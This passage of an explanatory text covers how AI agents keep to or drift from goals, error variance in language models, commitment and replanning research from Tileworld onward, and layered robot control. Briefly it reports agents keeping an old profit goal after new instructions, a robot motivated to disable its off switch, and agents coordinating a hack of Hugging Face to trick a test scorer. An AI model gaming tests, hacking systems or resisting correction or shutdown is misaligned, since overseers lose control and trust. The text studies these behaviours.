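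Newer models did much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found essentially no drift over 30 quarters in GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several others. Only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and had each newer model take over its portfolio and history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Models that reason before answering resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. The result still matters for companies that hand long jobs from one agent to another, because models that kept to the goal on their own didn't always return to it after taking over from a model that had drifted.

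In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the instructions with the emissions goal after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept making profits. This behavior looks like the chess robot's refusal to take up checkers, but it could also be inertia. The agents may not have noticed the change, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually adopted the new goal.

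Menon and colleagues acknowledge that resisting drift is also risky. They argue that agents' inability to stick to a goal for long currently limits the damage a deceptive agent could do, and that steadier agents may be harder to correct. Their second test environment, a simulated emergency room, shows why steadiness is not good in itself. Agents were instructed to put insured patients first, while the messages and the deaths of patients pushed them toward treating the sickest first. An agent with a perfect score would let a critically ill uninsured patient wait behind an insured one with a minor complaint, and most people would prefer it to drift.

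### Systematic and erratic errors

If agents tend to lose their way, perhaps the danger from capable machines is less that they will pursue a wrong goal relentlessly than that they will behave unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Suppose an agent should set a thermostat to 20 degrees. If it always chooses 23, its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its average squared error is 9. If it chooses 17 half the time and 23 the other half, its average is exactly right, but its variance and average squared error are both 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of this error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".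 It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more erratic, although about equally accurate. When asked a question about being switched off, Sonnet 4 answered differently nearly every time, which is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to stay switched on.

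The effect of model size was mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less erratic than smaller models' on easy questions but equally or more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn where to go sooner than how to get there reliably.

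Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they measure the share of error that comes from variance, or erratic behavior, and that share can rise while the danger falls. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has 1 and 2, the share rises from 40% to 67% even though the larger model has less error of both kinds.

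The choice of tasks matters more. A multiple-choice question has a known right answer, and the researchers believe none of their tasks set a seriously wrong objective. The chess robot's problem is that it pursues exactly the objective it received. Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers specify a goal badly, that mistake would come to dominate as models improve. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. This is evidence that agents can now pursue an aim persistently. But the agents were trying to trick a test's scorer, so the case doesn't show that they had goals beyond the test.

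Erratic errors are also easier to reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so 32 answers left about 3% of it, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but it can't cancel an order the agent has already placed or restore a file it has already deleted. And if an agent has the wrong goal, removing its erratic errors makes it pursue that goal more reliably.

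## When to keep to a plan and when to reconsider it

An agent with a sensible goal still has to decide, each time something changes, whether to reconsider its plan. The coffee robot never reconsidered and drove into a woman, while the robot that replanned after every step kept switching a lamp on and off for ever. Researchers use the term "commitment" for an agent's tendency to keep to a plan it has adopted. How much commitment an agent needs depends mainly on how fast the world changes and how long planning takes. Researchers have measured both effects since the early 1990s, mostly in one very simple simulated world.

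### Plans as a way of thinking less

The case for commitment came partly from philosophy. Bratman, a philosopher, wrote *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) with Israel and Pollack of SRI, the institute that had built Shakey. They start from the problem that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its reasoning. They argue that a plan not only lists actions but also reduces how much the agent has to think about afterwards. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can stop comparing other things she could do at that hour. She only has to work out how to get there, and she can ignore any option that would make her miss it.

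In the agent design by Bratman and colleagues, one part proposes ways to carry out existing plans, and another proposes new options when the surroundings change. A filter compares each option with the existing plans. The agent deliberates about compatible options and normally drops conflicting ones without further thought. The comparison must take much less computation than deliberation, so it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. A filter this simple will make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call it "leaky" if it lets conflicting options through and "clogged" if it blocks options that would have fitted.

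An agent with only this filter would keep to its plan even when that was dangerous. The design therefore includes an override, a set of conditions important enough to make the agent reconsider. If someone at another table asks for water while the coffee robot is crossing the room, the robot can ignore the request until it has delivered the coffee, but a fire alarm should trigger the override. The override only makes the agent weigh the old plan against the new option, and the agent may decide to keep the old plan.

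An option that conflicts with the plan can therefore lead to four results:

| | Deliberation would change the plan | Deliberation would not change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override triggers | The agent switches to a better plan | The agent wastes time |
| Override does not trigger | The agent misses a better plan | The agent saves time |

With a more sensitive override, an agent misses fewer chances to improve its plan but wastes more time reconsidering it. Setting a car's braking threshold involves a similar trade-off. Bratman and colleagues add that even deliberation that improves the plan takes time the agent could have used for something else, so missing a small improvement isn't always a loss.

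They also recommend leaving plans partly open. A woman who plans to buy a book with cash has to change her plan if she spends all her cash at lunch. If she has planned only to buy the book, she can pay by card. A partly open plan rests on fewer facts. At the illustrative rate used earlier, a plan that rests on two facts lasts 50 seconds on average before one of them stops being true, compared with 20 seconds for five facts. But the agent has to settle the open details later, possibly when it has less time.

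The 1988 design doesn't specify what should trigger the override. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, finds that later proposals detailed enough to use are either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. He points out that the override can't perfectly predict the outcome of deliberation, because an agent with such an override would not need to deliberate. The whole arrangement is also redundant if deliberation takes very little computation.

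Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider its plan when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. He imagines someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical and then hears that a favourite artist is playing in the Washington area. The artist's name might be enough to make her reconsider, before she has compared any prices or train times. A test like this will miss an option that looks ordinary but that some calculation would show to be much better.

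### What another thought is worth

Stuart Russell, whose coffee-fetching robot had a reason to disable its off switch, worked out a more general rule with Eric Wefald in 1991. They treat a piece of thinking as one more action the agent can take. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, a survey from 2001, give its value as

V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|)

Here S is a piece of thinking and |S| is how long it takes. Δ(S) is how much better, in expectation, the action chosen after thinking is than the one the agent would take now. TC is the loss caused by the delay. The agent does the piece of thinking with the highest value, repeats this until no piece has a positive value, and then acts.

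Suppose a delivery robot is about to take a main corridor, which takes 60 seconds. A side corridor takes 30 seconds if the door at the far end is open and 100 seconds if it is shut, because the robot then has to come back. Each is equally likely, so the side corridor takes 65 seconds on average and the robot chooses the main one. But it could first work out from a stored timetable whether the door is open. Half the time this would save 30 seconds, so the expected saving is 15 seconds. The robot should therefore do the calculation if it takes 5 seconds, but set off down the main corridor without it if it takes 20.

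If the side corridor took 70 seconds even with the door open, the robot would use the main corridor whatever the timetable showed, and even a second of thought would be wasted. Thinking is useful only if it might change what the agent does. Likewise, a car benefits from waiting for a better look before braking only if that look might change what it does.

Calculating the exact value of thinking would mean considering every line of thought that might follow, which could take longer than solving the original problem. Russell and Wefald's agent therefore considers one step of thinking at a time and assumes that it will act straight afterwards. This makes the calculation manageable, but the agent can stop thinking too early. Suppose the main corridor takes 60 seconds. The side corridor has two doors, each open half the time, and takes 30 seconds if both are open and 100 seconds otherwise. Checking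 both doors would save 30 seconds a quarter of the time, or 7.5 seconds on average, which is worthwhile if each check takes two seconds. But a robot that considers one check at a time won't make even the first, because if it found that door open, the side corridor would still take 65 seconds on average and it would keep to the main one.

The agent also estimates the improvement from its own model, so a stale model can mislead it about whether to reconsider as well as about what to do. The coffee robot assigned a probability of 0.001 to someone standing in its path. By its own scoring, finding her there would have let it take the safe route (worth 8) instead of hitting her (worth −1,000), so it would have valued another look at 0.001 × 1,008, or about 1 point. With the true probability of 0.05, another look was worth about 50 points. If looking lowered the score by 2 points, the robot would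 have skipped it because it expected to gain only about 1 point.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

To test such ideas, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld in 1990, a simulated grid on which an agent carries tiles to holes and avoids obstacles. Holes appear and vanish at rates the experimenter chooses. Pollack describes Tileworld in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* as intentionally artificial. It gives up realism so that researchers can change one condition at a time, which is hard with a real robot in a cafeteria.

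Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version of Tileworld without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. They varied the rate of change, γ, which is the number of steps the world takes for each step the agent takes. (This is not the γ that measures how much an agent values the future.) They also varied the planning time, p, which is the number of steps the agent stands still while making a plan. A cautious agent replanned after every step, a second kind after every four steps, and a bold agent only after completing its plan.

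When planning was slow, the bold agent did best. If a hole is 12 steps away and making a plan takes as long as two steps, the bold agent plans once and arrives after 14. The agent that replans every four steps makes three plans and arrives after 18, while the cautious agent makes twelve and arrives after 36. If the hole vanishes after 30 steps, the cautious agent gets nothing. When planning takes only one step, the three arrive after 13, 15 and 24, so caution is less of a handicap. Kinny and Georgeff found that as planning became faster, the cautious agent caught up with the bold one in fast-changing worlds, where a bold agent often walks to a hole that has already gone.

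A bold agent could avoid this mistake by replanning whenever its target vanished. Checking whether the target is still there should take far less computation than making a new plan, and if the target has gone, the old plan is useless. The agent would not have to replan much more often than before.

Replanning whenever a new hole appears is harder to justify, because most new holes are not worth a new plan. If an agent can also move diagonally and is near the middle of a 20-by-20 grid, a new hole in a random place has about a 20% chance of being closer than a target five steps away. The chance falls to 2% when the target is two steps away. An agent that stops to plan each time will lose p steps and usually decide to carry on as before. This suggests that an agent should become more committed as it approaches its target.

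Kinny and Georgeff's agents always knew exactly where every hole was without having to look, so the experiments test when an agent should reconsider its plan but not when it should check its surroundings. A real robot may have to turn its camera or drive over to find out that its target has gone. A better replanning policy would not have helped the Vending-Bench agents until they checked whether their delivery had arrived. Mistakes in Tileworld are also minor, since the agent loses some steps and a few points but never injures anyone.

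### How the benefit of commitment rises and falls

Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld that gave agents more to deliberate about. They now had to refuel, could carry several tiles but burned more fuel when they did, and got more points for tiles whose shape matched the hole. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The least committed agent interrupted itself to weigh every change it perceived, and the most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan.

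More committed agents generally scored higher. The difference between the most and least committed was small in a very slow world, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank again, but the least committed never outscored the most committed. The difference was statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest rates on Pollack's scale, which ran from 1 to 60.

Pollack attributes the curve to two effects that both grow with the rate of change. In a slow world, few new options turn up and the agent has plenty of time to consider each, so ignoring them saves little. As the world speeds up, the agent would have to consider more options in less time, so the filter saves more. But an agent in a fast world also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so succeeding at each one matters more and ignoring a good option does more harm. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly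 everything, so commitment could make little difference.

The cautious agent never outperformed the committed one in Pollack's trials, although Kinny and Georgeff had found that it could match it in fast-changing worlds. The two results are compatible, since the cautious agent matched the committed one only when planning took little time, and Pollack's least committed agent had to stop and deliberate at every change. Neither experiment gives a level of commitment that an engineer could copy for a warehouse robot. Pollack also found that, beyond a certain point, raising commitment stopped helping and lowering it stopped hurting. If that holds elsewhere, designers don't need to set the level very precisely.

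### Letting the agent choose its own commitment

In all these experiments, the designer fixed in advance how committed the agent was to its plans. This works badly for a robot in a café that is empty in the morning and full at lunchtime. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge instead had an agent use a version of Russell and Wefald's rule to decide at every step whether to reconsider. They say the agent should ideally deliberate only when doing so will change what it intends to do.

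Their agent couldn't determine this in advance, so it used an estimate. It divided the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes that had probably appeared since it last deliberated. If its target was closer than the result, it kept going; otherwise, it reconsidered. For example, if the average distance is 10 squares and two holes have probably appeared, the result is 5, so the agent keeps to a target three squares away but reconsiders one eight squares away.

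Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one, using 25 trials of 15,000 steps each and planning times of 0, 1, 2 and 4 steps. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both others at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its advantage over the bold agent shrank, and at 4 steps the two were about equally effective. The adaptive agent still made far fewer moves, which Schut and Wooldridge count in its favour. Making fewer moves earns no extra points, but it is an advantage if movement uses fuel or wears out parts.

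The bold agent also beat the cautious one in worlds that changed slowly, even when planning took no time. This is puzzling, because a cautious agent that replans when the world hasn't changed should make the same plan again. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that it is better to stick with a plan when the world is unlikely to change. The result may instead depend on some detail of the simulation, such as how the agent chose between holes.

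Their estimate is crude in two ways. It underestimates the distance to the nearest new hole. For an agent in the middle of the grid, the nearest of four randomly placed holes is on average about 60% as far away as a single hole would be, but the estimate uses 25%. It also doesn't subtract the time needed to make a new plan. When planning took longer, more holes appeared during it, so the adaptive agent reconsidered more often. Schut and Wooldridge consider this reasonable, because a plan that took a long time to make is more likely to be out of date. Russell and Wefald's rule also has an opposite effect, because slower planning is only worthwhile if it is expected to bring a larger improvement. Leaving out planning time may be one reason why the adaptive agent lost its lead when planning was slow.

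The adaptive agent also received the fixed rates at which holes appeared and vanished. Schut and Wooldridge planned to have the agent learn these rates by trial and error. With Simon Parsons, they also used a Markov decision process to find the best policy for reconsidering. This mathematical model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, so a computer can calculate the best action in every state in advance.

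If a computer can do that, the agent might not need plans at all. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried this. The obstacle is the one Ginsberg had raised against universal plans. On a grid with n squares on each side, the agent can be in n² places and each square may or may not contain a hole, so the number of states is

n² × 2^(n²)

A 4-by-4 grid has about a million states, a 7-by-7 grid about 10^16, and a 20-by-20 grid about 10^123. Simari and Parsons could solve the problem exactly only for grids up to about 4 by 4. For larger grids they used approximations, such as a table based on only the three nearest holes.

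On the 7-by-7 grid, this table beat Schut and Wooldridge's type of agent even when replanning took that agent no time. On the 20-by-20 grid, the planning agent did far better when the world changed slowly and never did worse when it changed quickly. The comparison partly measures how far the agents could see, because one of the two table-based agents on the large grid could see only three squares in each direction, while the planning agent could see the whole grid. Simari and Parsons call the work preliminary. It suggests that commitment is most useful where nobody can compute a good reaction to every situation in advance, as in most places where people would want a robot.

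### Learning when to plan

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained an agent to choose between reacting and planning. It reacts using neural networks that turn the current observation directly into a movement, and it plans using a search program that looks a set number of steps ahead. A third program, the chooser, decides which to use. It learns by trial and error to reach the goal in the least total time.

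The networks learned by imitating the planner on half of the tasks, so they are good at those and unreliable on the rest. The chooser therefore needs some sign of whether a task is familiar. Labiosa and Hanna trained four networks instead of one and measured how far their outputs differed. On a familiar task, the four might output moves of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which have a variance of 0.005. On an unfamiliar one, they might output 1.0, −1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, which have a variance of 0.625. Labiosa and Hanna didn't give the chooser the scene itself, because it would then have the same trouble with unfamiliar scenes as the networks.

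For tasks with a fixed list of moves, the system averages the probabilities that the four networks give to each move and measures how spread out the result is. This score is high if two networks strongly favor "left" and two strongly favor "right", but also if none of the four favors any move. Neither score reveals a mistake that all four networks make with confidence. The chooser therefore also receives the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, along with the same information from the last few decisions, so it can detect when the agent is making no progress.

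A reactive move takes one unit of time. A plan of k moves takes k units to carry out and another 0.5k to compute, so a ten-move plan takes 15 units. In real searches, computing time usually grows faster than this with plan length, so the formula favors long plans. The table shows the average total time on five simulated tasks for the chooser and for agents that always did the same thing. "Best fixed planner" means the planner using whichever of three plan lengths worked best on that task.

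| Task | Chooser | Always react | Best fixed planner | Chooser's decisions to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push boxes onto targets | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 (medium) | 44% |
| Fetch a key and open a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 (medium) | 24% |
| Move a robot arm round obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 (long) | 77% |
| Find a way through a maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 (long) | 51% |
| Steer across an open area with obstacles | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 (short) | 20% |

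The chooser was fastest on every task, but its advantage varied a lot. It cut the best fixed planner's time by 59% for the robot arm and 46% for the boxes, but only 8% for the door and 4% for the open area. An engineer with a task like the last two could do nearly as well with one well-chosen plan length. But a badly chosen length can be worse than not planning. Always making short plans took 306 units on the box task, more than twice as long as always reacting, because looking five moves ahead was seldom enough to find a solution. The last column counts decisions, and one decision to make a long plan can cover 15 moves, so the column doesn't show what share of the moves were reactive.

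In the open area, the reactive networks sometimes got stuck on objects, much like the robot in the alcove. Labiosa and Hanna's results suggest that the chooser detected this and switched to planning. This is a plausible way to handle dead ends, since the agent can react most of the time, which takes little computation, and plan its way out when reacting fails. On the box task, however, a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so the chooser has to switch to planning before the mistake.

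To find out which information mattered, Labiosa and Hanna removed the chooser's inputs one at a time. The average time over the five tasks rose from 24.1 to 43.5 units without the record of recent decisions, and to 36.8 without the uncertainty score. Most of the increase came from the box and arm tasks. Some inputs weren't always useful, since the chooser did slightly better on the boxes without the distance to the goal.

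The chooser also adapted sensibly when conditions changed. When every task was familiar to the networks, it stopped planning. When planning carried a higher penalty, it planned less, but the proportions of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same, so it seems to have learned when to plan better than how far ahead to plan. When actions sometimes went wrong at random, it reacted much more and largely gave up long plans. If each step has a 10% chance of being a random move, a 15-move plan has about a 21% chance of running without one, compared with 59% for a five-move plan.

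In a further test on three of the tasks, the networks kept learning from the planner's solutions while the chooser was learning. They improved until the chooser no longer planned at all. This resembles Schoppers's idea of storing the results of planning as reactions, except that the agent stores them as it goes. Labiosa and Hanna don't know whether the chooser would start planning again if the networks got worse, for example by forgetting what they had learned.

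The planner in these tests has a perfect model of the world, and nothing moves while it computes. Planning time counts against the agent, but the tests leave out the danger that Bratman and colleagues began with, that the world may change during planning and make the plan outdated. Labiosa and Hanna point out that language models face a similar choice between answering at once and reasoning first, but their tests covered only simulated movement tasks.

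The agent also carries out each plan open loop, without checking, until the last move or the end of the task. Real robots often make short bursts of movement this way, but a 15-move plan may be half of a task. The chooser can protect against surprises only by choosing shorter plans beforehand. Labiosa and Hanna suggest letting the chooser interrupt a plan already running. Even a very simple rule might help, such as stopping whenever the agent's target is no longer there.

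## Robots that combine slow planning with fast control

Labiosa and Hanna's agent either planned or reacted at any given moment, and its simulated world paused while it computed a plan. A real café keeps changing while a robot plans. But the robot can run two programs at once, so a slow planner can work on the route while a fast controller keeps the robot from hitting anything. In 1998, Gat described a three-layer version of this hybrid architecture as the de facto standard.

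The design was a response to two problems with reactive robots. Herbert, the can-collecting robot from Brooks's group, was very unreliable, and Gat knew of no record that it had ever retrieved a can without a mistake. Two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, had an easier job and collected small objects in dozens of trials without failing, but nobody could give them a different task without rewriting their program. At least three research groups, working more or less independently, then arrived at almost the same solution. Gat traces the earliest description to a 1989 thesis by Jim Firby at Yale.

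### One command through three layers

Gat's own version was ATLANTIS, which he built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Its controller links sensors to motors in tight loops and holds a library of simple behaviours, such as following a wall or driving to a point without collisions. Its sequencer selects which of these behaviours run and records what the robot has already tried. Its deliberator plans and makes maps, which takes longer. Gat sorts the layers by what they store. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores information about the past, and the deliberator stores predictions.

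Gat (1992), in *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture*, describes a simulated Mars rover that had to collect rocks from three sites and bring them to its home base. The command passes through the layers as follows:

1. The deliberator searches through possible orders of visits, taking fuel, deadlines and travel time into account, and puts its plan in a database.
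2. The sequencer reads the first step of the plan, which is to go to the green rocks. It takes only the location from this step and starts the navigation behaviour with that location as its target.
3. The controller steers towards the target and round whatever is in the way. It has to complete each pass fast enough for stable steering, which on most robots means many times a second.
4. While the rover drives, the deliberator keeps computing. After the green and blue rocks, it finds that there isn't enough fuel to fetch the red ones and get home, and it recommends refuelling first.
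5. The sequencer changes the target to the home base. On the way, the rover meets an obstacle that its cameras had missed, and goes round it. The deliberator never has to deal with the detour.

The plan is only advice. If the deliberator is slow, the rover keeps moving and avoiding obstacles, and Gat reports that a robot can still work with the deliberator removed. The simulated rover ran for over twenty hours in total and covered more than thirty kilometres. The simulation treated picking up rocks and refuelling as single steps that always worked, so it tested navigation much more thoroughly than handling.

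Gat also tested ATLANTIS on a real rover, Robbie, with three destinations and no map. Robbie set out for its second destination, but new obstacle data showed that the third would be easier to reach, so it went there first. It drove about forty metres at two metres a minute. It recalculated its direction only three times a minute, but at that speed it travelled just 70 centimetres or so between calculations.

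### Noticing failure

Gat's designs depend on cognizant failure, a principle he takes from Firby. A behaviour may fail, but it must almost always detect that it has failed, so that the sequencer can try another method. If each method for getting through a door fails 30% of the time and the sequencer can try three, the robot fails overall only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), provided the failures are independent and it always detects them. If it misses one failure in ten, the overall rate rises to about 6%, and in two-thirds of those cases the robot wrongly registers that it has gone through the door. Real failures are often not independent. For example, if the door is locked, every method of pushing it will fail.

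Gat also lets the controller store information only for a short, fixed time, except when filtering noisy sensor readings. This limits how long an outdated belief can do harm. For example, ultrasound from his robot Alfred sometimes glanced off a wall, which made the wall seem to vanish. Alfred therefore ignored any reading much longer than the last known distance to the wall and carried on as if the wall were still there, but it stopped if it travelled two metres without a valid reading.

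The robot Alfred entered a 1993 contest whose second event was to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had a map but not its own location on it. It followed a wall, recorded its turns in order, and had its deliberator compare them with the map until only one place matched. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although someone had to tell it when it was near the coffeepot because it had no sensor for that. One person wrote all the contest code in three days. Gat stresses that the planning was trivial, an exhaustive search of a small maze, which was enough because of the sequencer and the controller.

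### AuRA and TouringMachines

In Ronald Arkin's Autonomous Robot Architecture (AuRA), planning sets up the reactive layer and then stops. In *Planning to Behave*, Arkin and MacKenzie describe a mission planner that interprets the task, a navigator that plots a route of straight segments on a map, and a pilot that handles one segment at a time. For each segment, the pilot selects behaviours and sets their strength to suit the expected conditions. The behaviours then control the robot without using the map. Planning resumes only if they fail to reach the goal. The robot first looks for a new route on the map it has built along the way and, if that fails, on the map it started with.

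Tuning the behaviours in advance is useful because one setting seldom suits both a narrow corridor and an open hall. But AuRA, like the bold agent in Tileworld, keeps to its plan until something goes wrong, so it would probably not have noticed that Robbie's third destination had become the easier one. Its main behaviours, a constant pull towards the goal and a push away from obstacles, are the same ones that trapped a robot in an alcove. AuRA can free the robot, but only if the pilot treats a lack of progress as a failure.

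*TouringMachines* (Ferguson, 1992) controls simulated vehicles with three layers that run in parallel. A reactive layer deals with sudden obstacles, a planning layer works out routes, and a modelling layer predicts what other vehicles will do and where their goals will conflict with the vehicle's own. Each layer has its own access to the sensors and can send its own commands. In each short time slice, each layer may submit at most one command, and the vehicle carries out at most one. The layers' commands will therefore sometimes conflict, either because two layers respond differently to the same obstacle or because they respond to different things.

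Ferguson settles these disagreements with two kinds of rule. A suppressor rule deletes commands after the layers have submitted them. For example, the reactive layer normally steers away from lane markings, but a vehicle has to cross one to overtake. If the agent intends to overtake, a suppressor rule deletes the reactive layer's command and lets the planning layer's command through. A censor rule removes information before a layer receives it. In one of Ferguson's examples, a censor rule hides a particular obstacle from the reactive layer because another layer may already be dealing with it.

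Each layer can then work as if it were alone, which makes it easier to program and test. But the designer has to write rules that leave at most one command in every situation, and each rule switches off a protection. If the vehicle has finished overtaking but still records an intention to overtake, its reflex stays disabled and it may drift across the lane marking. If the planning layer mishandles the hidden obstacle, the reactive layer can't help, because it has no information about the obstacle.

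### A soccer tournament

All these designs leave open how often the planner should reconsider. Sahota tested this in *Reactive Deliberation* (1994) with one-on-one soccer between radio-controlled cars 22 centimetres long. A camera system tracked the cars and the ball, and the controllers could send 60 commands a second. The cars drove at up to one metre per second on a pitch less than two and a half metres long, so a plan could be out of date within a second.

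In Sahota's controller, a fast executor carried out one action at a time, such as following a path or defending the goal. Meanwhile, a deliberator ran several behaviours, such as "shoot" and "clear the ball". Each behaviour worked out an action in detail and submitted a bid estimating how useful the action would be, and the highest bid won. Sahota argued that a robot can't decide what to do without working out how to do it, because only the details show whether a shot is possible. He criticised ATLANTIS for leaving such details until the robot needed them.

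The full controller could interrupt an action at any time if a better one came up. A version that Sahota called "half-wit" considered alternatives only when an action had finished or timed out. A third, "no-wit", switched between attack and defence on a timer. In ten-minute games, the full controller beat half-wit 7–4 and no-wit 11–1, and half-wit beat no-wit 6–3.

Sahota thought this ranking was probably reliable and took the 7–4 result as evidence that frequent reconsideration is critical in dynamic worlds, but that evidence is weak. If two equally good controllers scored eleven independent goals between them, a particular one would get seven or more about 27% of the time. No-wit even beat an identical copy of itself 8–2. The 11–1 score is much harder to explain by luck, with a probability of about 0.3%, but it only shows that looking at the game is better than following a timer. Sahota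 acknowledged that he had designed, built and tested everything himself, and that he had not shown his architecture to be better than others even at soccer.

The result fits the Tileworld findings, where the cautious agent caught up with the bold one as planning became faster. Sahota's cars did not have to stop to think, so reconsidering did little harm to their play. He also found that the cars needed an internal model of their own motion to drive at one metre per second, and concluded that Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model was misleading.

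### Plan a little, act, look again

Engineers have another way to combine planning with feedback, called model predictive control. At each step, the controller uses a model of the robot to find the best sequence of movements over a short horizon of H steps:

minimise cost(x₀, u₀) + cost(x₁, u₁) + … + cost(x_{H−1}, u_{H−1}), where x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)

Here x₀ is the robot's current state as measured by its sensors, u₀ is the first movement and f is the model that predicts the next state. The cost is a number that the designer chooses, such as the distance from the middle of a corridor. The robot makes only the first movement. It then observes its new state, moves the horizon one step forward and solves the problem again, usually starting from the previous solution to save time.

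Feedback makes up for much of what the model leaves out. Suppose a sloping floor pushes a robot one centimetre to the left at every step, but the model assumes that the floor is flat. If the robot carries out a ten-step plan without checking its position, it ends up ten centimetres off course. With model predictive control, the robot detects the one-centimetre error after each step and plans a movement to cancel it. The floor pushes the robot another centimetre during that movement, so the error stays at one centimetre.

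A short horizon can still trap the robot. In the four-metre alcove described earlier, the robot stops 3.5 metres from the opening. To get out and come level with that spot on the other side of the wall, it has to drive roughly 8.5 metres, which takes about 28 seconds at 0.3 metres per second. With a five-second horizon, every plan that heads for the opening ends further from the charger than staying put, so the robot stays. Designers can lengthen the horizon, which takes more computing at every step, or have a slower planner give the controller a route to follow.

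Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) point out in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that model predictive control also needs an explicit model of how things move and an explicit objective function. Both are hard to write down for a task such as folding a crumpled shirt, so many researchers train networks on demonstrations instead.

### Pairing a large network with a small one

These networks, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, and output movements. Training on text and pictures gives them general knowledge, but they are slow. According to Black and colleagues, a speed-optimised version of one such model, with seven billion parameters, still took 321 milliseconds to respond on a powerful processor. A robot that makes 50 movements a second needs a new movement every 20 milliseconds.

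One solution is to split the network into a large, slow part that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a small, fast part that moves the limbs. The company Figure reports that in Helix, which it announced for its humanoid robots in February 2025, the large part updates seven to nine times a second and the small part 200 times. NVIDIA reports rates of 10 and 120 times a second for GR00T N1, from March 2025. Google's Gemini Robotics, from the same month, ran its large part in a data centre and a smaller part on the robot. Google reports that the system produced 50 movements a second and took about a quarter of a second to respond to an image.

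Later versions look more like the three-layer robots. Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, works with a separate reasoning model that divides a job into steps. Helix 02, from January 2026, adds a third network that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The layers now learn from data, but they divide the work much as Gat's layers did.

Splitting the network has disadvantages too. Black and colleagues mention that the fast part has to stay small and that the pair needs its own training method. The fast part also works from old guidance. If the slow part takes an eighth of a second per update and starts the next one immediately, its guidance is an eighth of a second old when it arrives and a quarter of a second old when the next update replaces it.

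*Acting While Understanding* (2026) treats this as a training problem. If the fast part always receives current guidance in training, it may struggle when guidance arrives late on a real robot. The developers therefore train it on guidance from a randomly chosen earlier moment, up to about a second before, together with the robot's current state and recent movements. This should teach the fast part to allow for ordinary delays. But if a person changes her mind about which cup she wants, the fast part still can't respond to the change until that information comes through the slow part.

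### Half a second without looking

Most of these systems also use action chunking, in which the network produces a series of movements from each image it processes. In Black and colleagues' experiments, each chunk contained 50 movements, one every 20 milliseconds. The standard method carried out 25 of them, moving the robot open loop for half a second, and then paused while the network computed the next chunk. Computing and transmitting each chunk took about 90 milliseconds, so the last movement was based on an image nearly 0.6 seconds old. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in that time.

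Looking more often causes a different problem. Suppose a robot arm can reach past a bottle on the left or on the right. One chunk goes left, but the next, computed from a slightly different image, goes right. The arm jerks if it switches between them, and goes straight into the bottle if the software averages the two. Long chunks prevent this dithering, just as commitment did for the agents in Tileworld.

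The pauses also slow the robot down and make it move differently from the demonstrations the network learned from. But if the robot keeps moving while the network computes, it will be somewhere else by the time the new chunk is ready.

### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, adapts inpainting, an image-editing technique in which a program fills in the missing part of a picture to match the rest. The robot continues with its old chunk while the network computes a new one. The software uses recent delays to estimate which movements the robot will make before the new chunk arrives. It freezes those movements and has the network fill in what follows.

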